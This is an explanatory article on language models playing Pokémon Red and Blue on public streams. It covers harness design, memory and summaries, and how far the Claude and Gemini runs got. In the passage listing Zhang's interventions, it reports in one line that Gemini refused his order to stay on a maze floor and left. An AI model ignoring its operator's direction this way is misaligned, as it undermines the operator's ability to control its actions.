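# What AI Pokémon Streams Show About Models and Their Harnesses

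## How a language model plays Pokémon, and what a harness does

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are role-playing games by Game Freak for Nintendo's Game Boy, first released in 1996. The player guides a character through towns, caves and buildings, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them in turn-based battles. To finish, the player must win badges from eight gym leaders and then beat the Elite Four and the champion, five strong trainers fought in a row. Since February 2025, large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, have played these games on public streams that run for weeks or months. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet began with Red, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro started on Blue about a month later. Julian Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) points out that the two games are nearly identical apart from a few Pokémon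 that appear in only one version, so the choice of game makes little difference.

A language model takes in text and images and writes text, so it cannot press buttons itself. Software called a harness, which some writers call a scaffold, connects it to the game. The harness captures the screen, sends the picture to the model, turns the model's reply into button presses and stores information the model will need later. Viewers of a stream are therefore watching both the model and the harness, and a change to either can affect how far the character gets.

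### One step of play

The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy on an ordinary computer. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the main streams the emulator pauses while the model works, so a slow reply is no disadvantage in the game.

Soon after launch, David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who built the Claude stream, explained how it works in an interview, MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025). A blog analysis of the first broadcasts, also titled *Claude Plays Pokemon*, gives more detail. At the start of each step, the harness assembles one long message. It contains fixed instructions, a description of each tool, the model's notes so far, a summary of earlier play, the record of recent actions and, at the end, the latest screenshot. The harness also reads the game state from the emulator's memory and adds it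 as text next to the screenshot. This text lists the character's coordinates, money, badges and items, the health of each Pokémon, and which tiles on the screen are walkable.

The model then writes some reasoning, often a paragraph, followed by a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the harness can carry out. Claude had three tools in early 2025. One pressed a sequence of buttons, such as up, up, right. Another edited the notes. The third, the navigator, took the coordinates of a tile on the visible screen, found the shortest path there and pressed the buttons to follow it. Once the game has reacted, the harness takes a new screenshot, adds it to the record and starts the next step.

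The model receives nothing between screenshots. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* explains that if the character walks into a tree, the model doesn't see or hear the collision. It has to work out from the next screenshot that the character didn't move. The Gemini stream used much the same loop. The stream's developer, Joel Zhang, who has no affiliation with Google, added a grid over the screenshot and let the model hand a hard decision to a second, specialised instance of Gemini. Zhang's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describes the loop in seven stages.

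### The context window, and why a long run needs notes

Each time the harness calls the model, it sends one message, and the model works only from that message and what it learned in training. The message has a maximum size, called the context window, which engineers measure in tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit was 200,000 tokens. When Hershey gave the interview, the stream had been up for about three days and the model had taken 16,884 actions, each with its own screenshot, which was more than any context window of the time could hold.

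The harness therefore discarded old material. After every 30 actions the model wrote a summary, which replaced the record of those actions. At that rate, three days of play produced some 560 summaries. Each was written from a record that began with the previous summary, so a fact from the first hour would have to be copied some 560 times to remain in the last one. Hershey found that summaries meant to keep everything grew long, so he gave Claude a knowledge base, a set of notes outside the conversation history that the model can edit at any time and the harness includes in every message. Other harnesses summarised at different intervals. Zhang's did so roughly every 100 actions, and a very small one from 2026 every 20 turns.

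A larger context window helps only to a point. Gemini 2.5 Pro could accept more than a million tokens, but Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that once the history grew well past 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from it when a new plan was needed. The report calls this observation anecdotal.

Notes can also do harm. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page* (2026), the developer of the 20-turn harness describes an early test in which a small local model noted that "All movement directions fail." For more than 1,800 turns afterwards, the model relied on that note instead of the live screen, and the developer gave up on the run. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reproduces useful notes by Claude Opus 4.6, including the coordinates of a wall it had confirmed to be solid and the advice to try every entrance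 of a maze, because different entrances lead to different places.

### Five parts of a harness

Karten and colleagues, who ran a Pokémon competition for AI agents, describe a harness by five parts, and their division is a convenient one.

State representation is the information the model receives about the game. It can range from a bare screenshot to a full text description of the map, the team and every character in view. The streams fall between these extremes and rely on text because the models of 2025 read Game Boy graphics badly. According to Google's report, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed the screen translated into text with data from the game's memory.

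Tools determine how much a single decision can accomplish. Claude's navigator could only move the character to tiles already on the screen, so the model still had to choose a direction and find a way around each obstacle. Gemini had no such tool, but it could call a pathfinder, which was another instance of Gemini instructed to find a route. That route could cross a whole map.

Memory covers the summaries, the notes and any map the harness keeps for the model. Zhang's harness built a minimap that filled in as the character explored, and sent it to Gemini as text. Zhang defended this by arguing that people form mental maps as they play, which language models could not yet do.

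Feedback tells the model how its last actions went. At minimum, it is the next screenshot. The Claude navigator also returned an error message when it found no path. A harness may also add a critic, a second model instance that reviews the player's work. Zhang's page from June 2025 describes an observer that criticised Gemini's play every 25 turns, and the blog analysis of the first Claude broadcasts describes a second model that checked the knowledge base after each summary. Karten and colleagues therefore seem to be wrong when they write that the streams had no explicit mechanism of this kind as of mid-2025.

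The last part is fine-tuning, which is extra training on the task itself, and the streams used none. Hershey told MLOps Community that part of the appeal was putting Claude in an environment it had never been trained for. But Claude's general training data contained a great deal of writing about Pokémon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already name the gym leaders in order.

### The game as a series of obstacles

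Red and Blue let the player wander, but certain places stop anyone who has not solved them. These are the ones that matter most in the runs:

1. Mt. Moon is a cave between the first and second badges. Ladders join its floors and many of them lead nowhere useful, so the player has to remember which ones are dead ends.
2. The Rocket Hideout lies under an arcade in Celadon City. Arrow tiles send the character spinning across the floor, and the player must trace where a slide will end before stepping on it.
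3. Silph Co. is an eleven-storey office with locked doors and teleport tiles. It demands a key, and a record of which tile leads where.
4. The Safari Zone ends each visit after a fixed number of steps. Within that allowance the player must cross several maps to fetch two things: the move Surf, which carries the character over water, and an item to exchange for Strength, which moves boulders.
5. Cinnabar Mansion stands on an island. Its switches open some doors and shut others, so a correct route depends on the present state of the switches as well as on the floor plan.
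6. Victory Road is a cave where boulders must go onto floor switches. A careless push can spoil the puzzle, which makes the order of moves important.
7. The Elite Four and the champion fight one after another, with no visit to a healing centre in between. Preparation counts for most here: a strong enough team, and a bag of medicine bought in advance.

The order is not completely fixed; a player can visit the Safari Zone before Silph Co., for example. There are also smaller barriers between the large ones. A tree blocks the third gym until the player finds the move Cut and teaches it to a Pokémon, and inside the gym two hidden switches open the way to the leader. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes a specialised network trained on the early game, lists tree-cutting and puzzles among the hurdles its agents had not attempted.

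### Long-run coherence and the abilities around it

Hershey valued the game as a measure of how well a model could "stay coherent over hours and hours and hours" while it took in new information. Long-run coherence means keeping goals, beliefs and plans useful and consistent with one another over thousands of steps. *Gemini 2.5* uses the term in much the same way, for pursuing distant goals despite setbacks, real or hallucinated. In *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), agents edit a recording of a whole playthrough to make it faster, and coherence means being able to change one part of a route over many rounds without breaking the rest.

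On the Claude stream, Claude let all its Pokémon faint on purpose in Mt. Moon, which returned the character to a healing centre outside the cave. It then deleted its notes on Mt. Moon after wrongly concluding that it had got through. The harness supplied the character's location as text, so trouble reading the screen does not explain the error very well.

Three other abilities affect progress and are easy to confuse with coherence: vision, route knowledge and battle skill. Vision is the first difficulty in practice. In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, puts it as a question: "What do these pixels mean?" Route knowledge is knowing where to go next, which a model may have learned in training. Battle skill is needed only for short periods, and most of the information a player needs in a battle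 is on the screen. Bradshaw thought both Claude and Gemini handled battles well in 2025 but got lost and distracted elsewhere.

In a real run these are hard to separate. Claude once mistook an ordinary house in Cerulean City for the healing centre and recorded in its knowledge base that it was standing at the entrance. An error in vision had become an error in memory, which could misdirect later plans. Tools can also make a model look more coherent simply by giving it less time to forget its goal. A commenter under Bradshaw's article observed that a model that spends all day in a maze forgets what it meant to do on the far side, while one with a good pathfinder gets through in a turn or two.

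### Comparing one run with another

The streams sometimes provide a natural experiment, in which something changes for outside reasons while most other conditions stay the same, so we can compare results before and after the change. If Anthropic releases a new Claude and it runs in a harness that Hershey has barely changed, the difference in progress is fair evidence about the model. The streams are rarely controlled experiments, in which a researcher would change only the model and repeat the run many times.

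A confounder weakens that evidence. It is something other than the model that also differs between two runs and could explain the result. Suppose a new model is introduced together with a better map and soon clears a maze that the old model couldn't. The improvement could be due to the model or the map. Ten more runs wouldn't show which, because they would only measure the combined effect more precisely.

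Luck affects runs a great deal, so repeating them does help. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag happened to be full and it could not accept an item it needed. Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied enormously between attempts. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and that newer models would be out by then.

Karten and colleagues complain that the projects report steps, actions and turns with no shared definitions. Even the same word can mean different things. On the Claude stream, an action was one round of reasoning followed by a command, and a single navigator command could walk the character across the screen. *Gemini 2.5* also gives the length of a route in actions, usually up to 50 and in an extreme case 150, but there the word evidently refers to individual moves.

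Even within one harness, models differ in how many buttons they press per turn. In the 2026 test with 20-turn summaries, Claude Fable 5 pressed an average of 3.3 buttons per turn. Claude Opus 4.8 never pressed more than three, and a small Qwen model pressed only one in 60% of its turns. A model that presses more buttons per turn can finish in fewer steps without having found a shorter route.

Google reported its Pokémon milestones in hours to account for the time models take over each action. But on a stream with a frozen emulator, the hours also depend on how fast the company's servers respond and whether the clock is running. The counters on the Gemini stream did not run for roughly the first 48 hours. A faster run can also take more steps. In the competition that Karten and colleagues held on the opening of a later game, Pokémon Emerald, the winning entry reached the first badge in 40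 minutes and 1,608 steps. The entry with the fewest steps, 649, took just over two hours and came fifth.

Fujinuma and colleagues count frames, the images that the console draws at about 60 per second. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames, or roughly 45 minutes of game time, to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or roughly 11 minutes. Frame counts are a good measure of how direct the play was, but they don't include how long the model spent thinking or how many times the harness had to call it.

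## Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Pokémon Red, 2025

David Hershey began working on a Pokémon-playing Claude in June 2024, around the time Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At work, he helped Anthropic's customers build agents, systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, and he wanted one of his own to learn from. He told Engadget he was looking for situations where Claude "needs to work over a very long period of time". A colleague had already tried connecting Claude to the game. Hershey also remembered Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 stream in which more than a million people steered one character by typing commands into the chat.

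Hershey also had practical reasons for choosing Pokémon. ZenML's *Building and Deploying a Pokemon-Playing LLM Agent at Anthropic*, a write-up of his MLOps Community interview, says he wanted a project engaging enough to keep him working on it for months. Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, a summary of his Latent Space interview *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon*, adds that the game is forgiving of a player who does nothing.

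At first, people at Anthropic treated it as an event when Claude left the house and found Professor Oak, who gives the player a first Pokémon. Hershey repeated the test with each major model. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the house. The June 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet got out and wandered around, and the October 2024 update got a Pokémon and went somewhat further. Hershey told Engadget that with 3.7 Sonnet, "you could squint and see signs of life."

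### The result Anthropic published

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Its announcement, *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), charts progress through Pokémon Red against the number of actions taken. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders and earned the third badge, Lt. Surge's, at about 35,000 actions. The older Sonnet models stopped very early, and Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the starting house.

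The chart has one line per model, and the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind each line. Only 3.7 Sonnet had extended thinking, the option to reason at length before answering, so some of the gain may come from more thinking per action. The prompts may also have differed, since Hershey usually deleted instructions when he moved to a new model. But a few lines of prompt are unlikely to explain why one model failed to leave a house and another won three badges.

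Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025) estimates that 35,000 actions would take roughly 140 hours, based on the public stream's rate of about 12,000 actions in 48 hours. People who log their playing times finish the whole game in about 26 hours. Bradshaw concluded that Claude played worse than a six-year-old. Several commenters objected that people who finish a game and record their time are keen players. One recalled being unable to leave the game's first room at eight or nine, because the player has to stand on a carpet and press down to exit. This is a fair objection to the 26-hour figure, but it does less to explain the days that Claude later spent in single places.

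### The harness, part by part

All the models on the main streams have played versions of the game with colour added, according to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* (2026). On the Claude stream, the harness also drew coordinates over each screenshot and marked the walkable tiles. Hershey had Anthropic's coding agent write much of the software, including this overlay.

The game-state text also gave each Pokémon's level and the remaining uses of each move, so Claude didn't have to open a menu to check them. The navigator computed routes from the game's tile data, but only within the visible screen, so Claude still had to do most of the work in a maze.

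At launch, the knowledge base had four headings: current status, game progress, current objectives and inventory. According to Summify, it could hold 8,000 tokens and the fixed instructions took about 1,000, while a full message ran to about 100,000, most of it recent history and screenshots. Claude's lasting notes therefore made up at most about 8% of a full message.

After each summary, the harness cleared the history and put the summary at the start of a new one. The critic then checked the knowledge base for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps, and sent Claude its comments.

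Hershey rebuilt Claude's memory system after an early run failed. In the new version, Claude could edit, archive, load and put away separate text files for short-term and long-term notes. Claude tended to keep one file for the area it was exploring and others for strategy, goals and progress.

The evidence for these details varies in quality. Hershey published a simplified *Claude Plays Pokemon* starter version. Its description covers an emulator called PyBoy, code that reads the game's memory, and an agent that sends Claude the screenshot and game state and carries out the commands Claude returns. It lists no navigator, knowledge base or critic. It is an inference that the stream itself ran on PyBoy. Hershey described the navigator, the knowledge base and the summaries in interviews. The four headings and the moment when the critic stepped in come from the blog analysis *Claude Plays Pokemon*,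 which is based on the first broadcasts and warns that the harness has changed since.

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have seen the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the top of every message. Anthropic described it as mostly tips on using the tools, with a few reminders such as not to trust prior knowledge of the game. The longer version in the blog analysis is Claude's guess.

The parts missing from the starter version evidently mattered. An anonymous tester for *Research Notes* ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Hershey's basic code and found that results depended heavily on the tools around the model. Without a more refined harness, all three models had trouble getting out of the character's bedroom.

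### The public runs

The stream opened in the week of the release. Bradshaw counts a short test as Run 1. Run 2 won two badges, and the stream's operator ended it at 35,000 actions. Run 3 started in early March and was still going on 19 April, when it stood at about 215,000 actions and three badges. That is six times as many actions as on Anthropic's chart, for the same number of badges. (Some viewers leave out the test and number the runs one lower.)

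A commenter under Bradshaw's post suggested dividing Claude's weaknesses into vision, memory and executive function (the ability to choose goals, weigh them against each other and drop the ones that fail). These weaknesses combined in most of Claude's failures, but the accounts are often detailed enough to show which came first.

### Mt. Moon

In Run 3, Claude spent its first day in Mt. Moon getting lost. It tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, searched solid walls for exits, and kept taking the nearest ladder, which led to a dead end. Poor vision explains some of this, because Claude had trouble telling obstacles from open ground even with the overlay.

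Memory accounts for more of Claude's trouble. One viewer saw Claude record that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through the eastern barrier, then try the barrier again whenever it came into view. The note was correct and still in the file, but Claude didn't act on it. The same viewer saw Claude reach a ladder it had rarely found before, then turn back to check one it had seen hundreds of times. Claude seemed drawn to places its notes mentioned often, which is a poor way to explore. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* (2025) similarly describes 3.7 Sonnet as a diligent note-taker that rarely seemed to read what it had written.

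About 25 hours in, Claude lost a battle and woke up at the healing centre outside the entrance to Mt. Moon. Justis Mills's *The Blackout Strategy* (2025) reports that Claude thought it was on the far side of the cave. It recorded the cave as cleared and therefore deleted its notes on the route. The critic, which was meant to catch such mistakes, agreed that Claude had finished the cave and should go straight on to Cerulean City.

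There was no open road to Cerulean, so Claude bumped into walls for a while and wandered back into the cave. It took this to mean it had gone backwards. It reasoned that the quickest way out was to lose a battle on purpose and wake up at the healing centre again. It wrote a file on the method, called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy", and relied on it more than any of its other notes. By the time Mills wrote, Claude had deliberately lost its whole team at least eight times in a row, counting the plan as a success each time it woke at the healing centre.

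The map made the mistake easier to keep making, because Route 4 lies on both sides of the mountain. Claude correctly knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean but, as a viewer pointed out, took the near side for the whole road. This false belief, rather than misreading the screen, started the trouble. It led Claude to replace accurate notes with wrong ones, which kept it pursuing the wrong goal for most of the next two days.

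Claude got out after 68 or 69 hours in all. According to one viewer, the critic had finally detected the loop, and Claude then decided to go through the cave after all. The critic had therefore both strengthened the error and helped to end it, so it is hard to say whether it was worth having in this run.

In Run 2, Claude had taken 78 hours to cross Mt. Moon. At the stream's usual pace, that is around 19,500 actions, more than half of its total for the run. Viewers described much more variation in Mt. Moon than the ten hours between Runs 2 and 3, perhaps because they counted later trips, but these are the only two recorded times for a first crossing. The attempts differed more than those times suggest. In Run 3, Claude had a better memory system and explored a little more efficiently, but then lost some 40 hours to a strategy it never came up with in Run 2. Mills thought the new memory had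 helped slightly overall, but with one crossing under each system, the difference could just as well be luck.

### Cerulean City

In Run 2, Claude got stuck in Cerulean City because it had not understood that it needed to visit Bill, a character who lives outside the city, to advance the story. It walked in circles, re-entered the same buildings and speculated that the game was broken. Its knowledge base filled up with false statements about its progress and next steps, which led it back to the city's southern wall again and again. The operator remarked that "some runs just are cursed" and let viewers vote on a reset. Misreading the screen could have prolonged any one visit to the wall, but it doesn't explain why Claude wouldn't try anything else.

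In Run 3, Claude did find Bill but then couldn't find the way south. The player has to walk through a particular house, leave by the back and follow a path on the right (van der Velde, *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red*, 2025). Landymore, in *One of the World's Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck* (2025), watched Claude rule out one location after another while repeating that it had to find the "gatehouse" to Route 5. Landymore thought the missing step was to cut down some trees, but that is probably wrong at this stage of the game, because the player learns to cut trees only in the next city.

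Van der Velde also saw the search end, when Claude got through the house after dozens of hours. Claude then noticed a person standing outside the gym, to whom it had almost certainly spoken before, and jumped down a ledge to talk to them. Characters can't climb back up ledges, so Claude was in the city again. It had read the screen well enough to spot the person and reach them, but within a few moves of success it lost track of the goal it had been pursuing for days.

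The next delay looks more like a vision problem. Claude wandered into a back garden with an unmarked exit, stood beside the exit, and then walked away to the west.

### The stall after Flash

Run 3 eventually left Cerulean. At about 118,000 actions, Claude obtained HM05, an item that teaches Flash, a move that lights up dark caves. Over the next three weeks, Claude took another 97,000 actions without reaching another milestone. If the harness was still summarising every 30 actions, Claude condensed its recent history more than 3,000 times in that period.

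Flash may not have helped Claude much. A viewer of a later run pointed out that the harness highlights walkable tiles even in the dark, so Claude can cross an unlit cave without Flash. The overlay of early 2025 already listed walkable tiles. Flash helps human players see in dark caves, but Claude still had trouble deciding where to go after collecting it.

No account traces this stall decision by decision, as Mills did for the blackouts, so the causes are harder to separate. The best evidence comes from *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month* (2025), in which Coombes found Claude in Mt. Moon with Pokémon at levels as high as 39. The wild Pokémon there are so weak that a team could hardly reach level 39 on a first visit, so Claude had probably returned to a place it had finished weeks earlier. A wrong goal or a lost record of progress would cause that, but misread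 pixels alone probably wouldn't. However, this single sighting isn't enough to explain all 500 hours.

Claude also handled competing goals badly throughout the run. Bradshaw quotes an unnamed friend who noticed that it could train its team or move forward but not both at once, and that it gave up training as soon as the team was moderately hurt. The friend guessed that Claude would have got ten times further if a person had offered a hint about once an hour. Nobody tested this guess, but it fits the failures in Cerulean and Mt. Moon, where one correct hint at the right moment could have saved days.

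Anthropic had praised 3.7 Sonnet for trying several strategies and questioning its assumptions, and the stream doesn't quite refute this. Hershey told Engadget that the new model still acted on a guess for hours, but that older ones would have gone on forever. Claude did leave Mt. Moon. But a model that needs two days to give up a false belief can't get far in a game where it can easily and regularly form new ones.

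### Why Hershey kept the harness simple

Hershey wanted to come as close as possible to giving a model a game with no preparation and letting it work things out. He could have programmed a route for Claude to follow, but he told Engadget that this would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which everyone at Anthropic already knew it could do.

His experience with earlier models led him to the same approach. ZenML reports that he removed complexity from the agent over time. Many of his prompt instructions had been "band-aids" for one model's weaknesses, and the next model often did better without them. According to Summify, he had also become less confident that he knew how an AI should go about being intelligent. He didn't trust Claude's memorised knowledge of the game to help, since it sometimes produced confident mistakes, which is why the system prompt included the reminder.

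He did help where Claude's poor vision was the obstacle. The navigator, the overlay and the game-state text all compensate for it without telling Claude what to do next. The critic and the new memory files are harder to reconcile with the principle, because they helped with judgement and planning. He removed the critic from later versions of the harness.

Viewers disagreed about how much additional scaffolding would have helped. Mills argued that no amount of it could reliably correct a model's false beliefs, because the same scaffolding that catches some errors records others as facts, and that the only real remedy was a stronger model. A reader replied that the loops would be easy to break by describing the plan to another instance of Claude, without the accumulated notes, and asking whether it made sense. That instance would have learned from training that the only way to Cerulean at that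 point is through Mt. Moon. The proposal is plausible, and it would have addressed the critic's main weakness, which was that it assumed the notes were true. Others under Bradshaw's post suggested separate contexts for battles, navigation and long-term planning. The objection to this was that a harness built around one game's difficulties reveals little about the model inside it.

Hershey accepted that such a simple harness would mean slow progress. During launch week he told The Information that he didn't expect 3.7 Sonnet to finish the game. He thought that even if it escaped Mt. Moon, it would struggle badly with the Safari Zone's step limit, because efficient routes were "not what we're good at yet". Claude never got far enough in these runs to test that prediction. By mid-April Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a more elaborate harness, had gone nearly twice as far through the game.

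## Gemini 2.5 Pro finishes Pokémon Blue, 2025

Joel Zhang, a 30-year-old software engineer, began streaming on 28 March 2025, a few days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. He took the idea from the Claude stream. He thought the software around Claude had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini would get with the right tools. He explains in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* that he chose Blue because Claude was already playing Red and because Blue was the first Pokémon game he had ever played.

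Unlike Hershey, Zhang meant to build a harness that could take a model through the whole game. He built it live, adding parts as Gemini ran into trouble, so it changed from week to week. According to *Gemini 2.5*, he particularly wanted to find out how little of the screen he had to translate into text. This section describes the version of the harness he had by May 2025.

### What Gemini received

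Gemini received the gridded screenshot from the mGBA emulator, along with text about the character's position, the team and the map. The system prompt gave Gemini the goal of beating Pokémon Blue, explained how the text corresponded to the screen, and included a few general tips.

The minimap was the most elaborate part. The harness read from the emulator's memory whether each tile was ground, water, grass, a tree that Cut can remove, or a spinner (an arrow tile). It also labelled warps (doors, ladders and cave entrances that lead to another map). The harness put all of this into the context as structured text, with coordinates and a count of how often the character had stood on each tile.

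This map probably helped Gemini decide where to go as well as how to get there. The system prompt included an instruction to explore, and the map showed where the unexplored ground began. After the first completion, Zhang left the stream running in the finished game, and viewers watched Gemini get lost in Mt. Moon. One viewer suggested that this happened because Gemini had been there before, so the minimap no longer had any blank areas to draw it towards the exit. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that some of Gemini's apparent sense of direction came from the harness.

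For one stretch of the game, Zhang removed the images. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model then played "roughly as well as without the vision information", evidently a slip for "with". *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on the report, concludes that the picture did not matter. That goes a little far, since the test covered only one part of the game, has no published figures, and used text that Zhang had designed to replace the picture. Still, the result means that misread pixels are a much less likely cause of Gemini's mistakes than they were of Claude's.

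Every 100 turns, a summary replaced Gemini's history. These summaries accumulated in the context, and the harness condensed them every 1,000 turns. If a turn is the same as an action, the second run produced about 370 summaries, and the harness condensed them only 36 times. A fact from the first hour therefore had far fewer chances to be lost in a rewrite than on the Claude stream.

Gemini also kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with others for contingency plans, preparation, exploration and the make-up of the team. It seems to have had no free-form notes like Claude's, since Zhang's page from June still lists the ability to write down important things as a possible future feature. Anything Gemini needed to remember had to be in the summaries, the goals or the map.

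The critic, called Guidance Gemini, read the same context as the player. It pointed out hallucinations and poor decisions, and wrote what Zhang called a "Walkthrough", a suggestion of what to do next. Zhang had decided that giving Gemini a real walkthrough would be unfair, so this one came entirely from what Gemini had learned in training. He warned that it was often wrong or incomplete.

### The two helpers

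Both helpers were instances of Gemini with narrower prompts. The pathfinder was prompted to simulate a route-finding algorithm in its reasoning and then check the route against the map. Zhang gives the example of breadth-first search, which marks every tile one move from the start, then every tile two moves away, and so on until it reaches the destination, and then traces the route back. Ordinary software does this almost instantly, but the pathfinder did it in words, often over more than 100,000 tokens of context.

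A commenter on Bradshaw's article *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* said Gemini was not allowed to use the pathfinder to enter unexplored tiles. If so, the tool was most useful for crossing ground Gemini had already covered, and Gemini had to discover new areas without it.

The other helper, the boulder puzzle strategist, worked on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. They resemble Sokoban, a game about pushing crates around a warehouse, where a crate pushed into a corner is stuck for good. Its prompt described how boulders move, what the puzzle required and how to write out a solution. The helper simulated sequences of pushes until it found one that worked. Zhang added the helper after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles on its own and was making slow progress on the other two. With the new prompt, Gemini solved some of the complex puzzles on the first try.

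Neither helper contained any code for solving puzzles, so their success is evidence of the model's own ability. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, couldn't find routes of similar length and often failed on simpler ones. But success also depended heavily on how the harness presented a problem to the model. On floor B3F of the Rocket Hideout, both an item and the right staircase lie to the south, but reaching them requires a long detour. Playing turn by turn, Gemini kept being drawn towards the nearby goal. The paper calls this a "topological trap" and reports the same pattern on Route 13, a maze with a single correct way through, and in one of the boulder puzzles. Given the whole B3F maze as one problem, the pathfinder solved it in one go, so the model could evidently work out the route, though it did not do so while also playing the game.

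*Gemini 2.5* also notes that Gemini wrote most of the text of both helper prompts, and presents this as a sign that models might soon make their own tools. *Continual Harness* (Karten et al., 2026), which Zhang co-wrote, calls the same helpers "hand-authored specialists". The two descriptions are compatible because, even if Gemini wrote the words, Zhang watched the stream, recognised which obstacles needed a specialist and decided to create one. Later runs left more of that work to the model.

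### What Zhang changed during the first run

These are the interventions on record:

- Zhang edited the prompt repeatedly. In one case, he noticed that Gemini hallucinated when it planned routes across several floors, so he discouraged such plans. A viewer also reported a reminder to use Surf when a long route crosses water.
- He told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain Team Rocket member twice to get the Lift Key, which works the elevator in the Rocket Hideout. Zhang described the need for a second conversation as a bug that the developers fixed in Pokémon Yellow.
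- On 14 April, he added the pathfinder, which got Gemini through the B3F maze.
- While Gemini was stuck on that floor, he also tried ordering it to stay there and solve the maze. Bradshaw reports that Gemini refused and left.
- He added the boulder puzzle strategist in Victory Road, near the end of the game.
- He limited the use of escape items and corrected glitches, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*.

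TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* called this "light developer intervention", which is reasonable relative to the number of decisions Gemini made. But Zhang mostly helped where Gemini was stuck, so a few changes could have had a large effect on how far it got.

Viewers asked whether this was cheating. Zhang replied that it wasn't, because his changes improved Gemini's general reasoning and decision-making. He said he had provided no walkthrough and no directions for places like Mt. Moon, with the Lift Key as the only exception. He added that the Claude harness had gone through similar refinements before its stream began. He accepted that opinions on the minimap would differ but didn't consider it cheating himself.

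Zhang's comparison with Claude is fair, because Hershey had spent about eight months on his harness before the public saw it, while Zhang did the equivalent work while streaming. His claim that the Lift Key was the only exception is harder to accept, because Gemini was also told to stay on B3F. Zhang may not have counted that instruction because Gemini ignored it.

The first run also had a practical problem that his reply didn't address. The harness kept changing during the run, so finishing the game did not prove that any one version of the harness could finish it. An edit that helped in Victory Road might have made play worse in the early caves. A reader raised this possibility soon after Gemini won, and only a new run with the finished harness could settle it.

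### Two completions

Gemini beat the champion on 2 May 2025 after 813 hours. On 17 May, Zhang started a new run with a clean memory. He reset it on 22 May, with what he called minor harness improvements, so that it would begin alongside the relaunched Claude stream. This time he promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini truly stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and start over. Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, and *Gemini 2.5* describes the run as fully autonomous.

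| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 March 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 03-25 | 05-06 |
| Harness | changed throughout | fixed |
| Hours to finish | 813 | 406.5 |
| Actions to finish | about 106,500 | 36,801 |
| Attempts at the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |
| Way to Cinnabar Island | Pallet Town and Route 21 | Seafoam Islands |

The hours come from Google, and the action totals come from people who followed the stream. An action here is one reply in which Gemini sends a sequence of button presses to the game.

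The first run took 2.0 times as many hours as the second (813 against 406.5) and about 2.9 times as many actions (106,500 against 36,801). The ratios differ because the average action took longer in the second run, about 40 seconds against 27. The newer version may have reasoned for longer before each reply or called its helpers more often, or Google's servers may have been slower. Nobody has published the data needed to tell which.

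The ratio of 2.9 may also be a little low. Bradshaw noted in April that nobody knew how many actions were missing from the first 48 hours or so, when the stream's counter was off. At the average pace of the remaining hours, Gemini would have taken about 6,700 actions in that time. If the observers' total excludes those actions, the first run took about 113,000 actions and the ratio rises to 3.1.

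### Why the second run was faster

The improvement may have come from the harness, which Zhang had spent the first run working on. The first run had no pathfinder for 17 of its 35 days and no boulder puzzle strategist until almost the end, while the second run had both from the start. Attempts at the Safari Zone fell from 17 to five, as one would expect from better route planning within the limit of 500 steps per visit.

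But Gemini had also changed between the runs, from the version dated 03-25 to the one dated 05-06, so any part of the difference could come from the model. Separating the effect of the model from that of the harness would have required running the old version in the finished harness, or the new version in an early one, and there is no record of either. The Safari Zone result doesn't settle the question because the pathfinder was itself an instance of Gemini, so a better model would also have made a better pathfinder.

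*Gemini 2.5* includes one comparison of two models in the same harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. Pro did much better, which shows that not just any model could finish the game with that harness. But Pro and Flash are different sizes, so the gap between them is little evidence of how much two versions of Pro released weeks apart would differ.

The prompt also changed for the second run, instructing Gemini to act as someone completely new to the game and to disregard anything it thought it knew about events and the locations of items and particular Pokémon. Google's team believes this prevented several hallucinations but may also have held Gemini back in a few places where its knowledge was correct. According to Zhang's page, the second run had no changes to prompts or tools, which presumably means none were made during the run.

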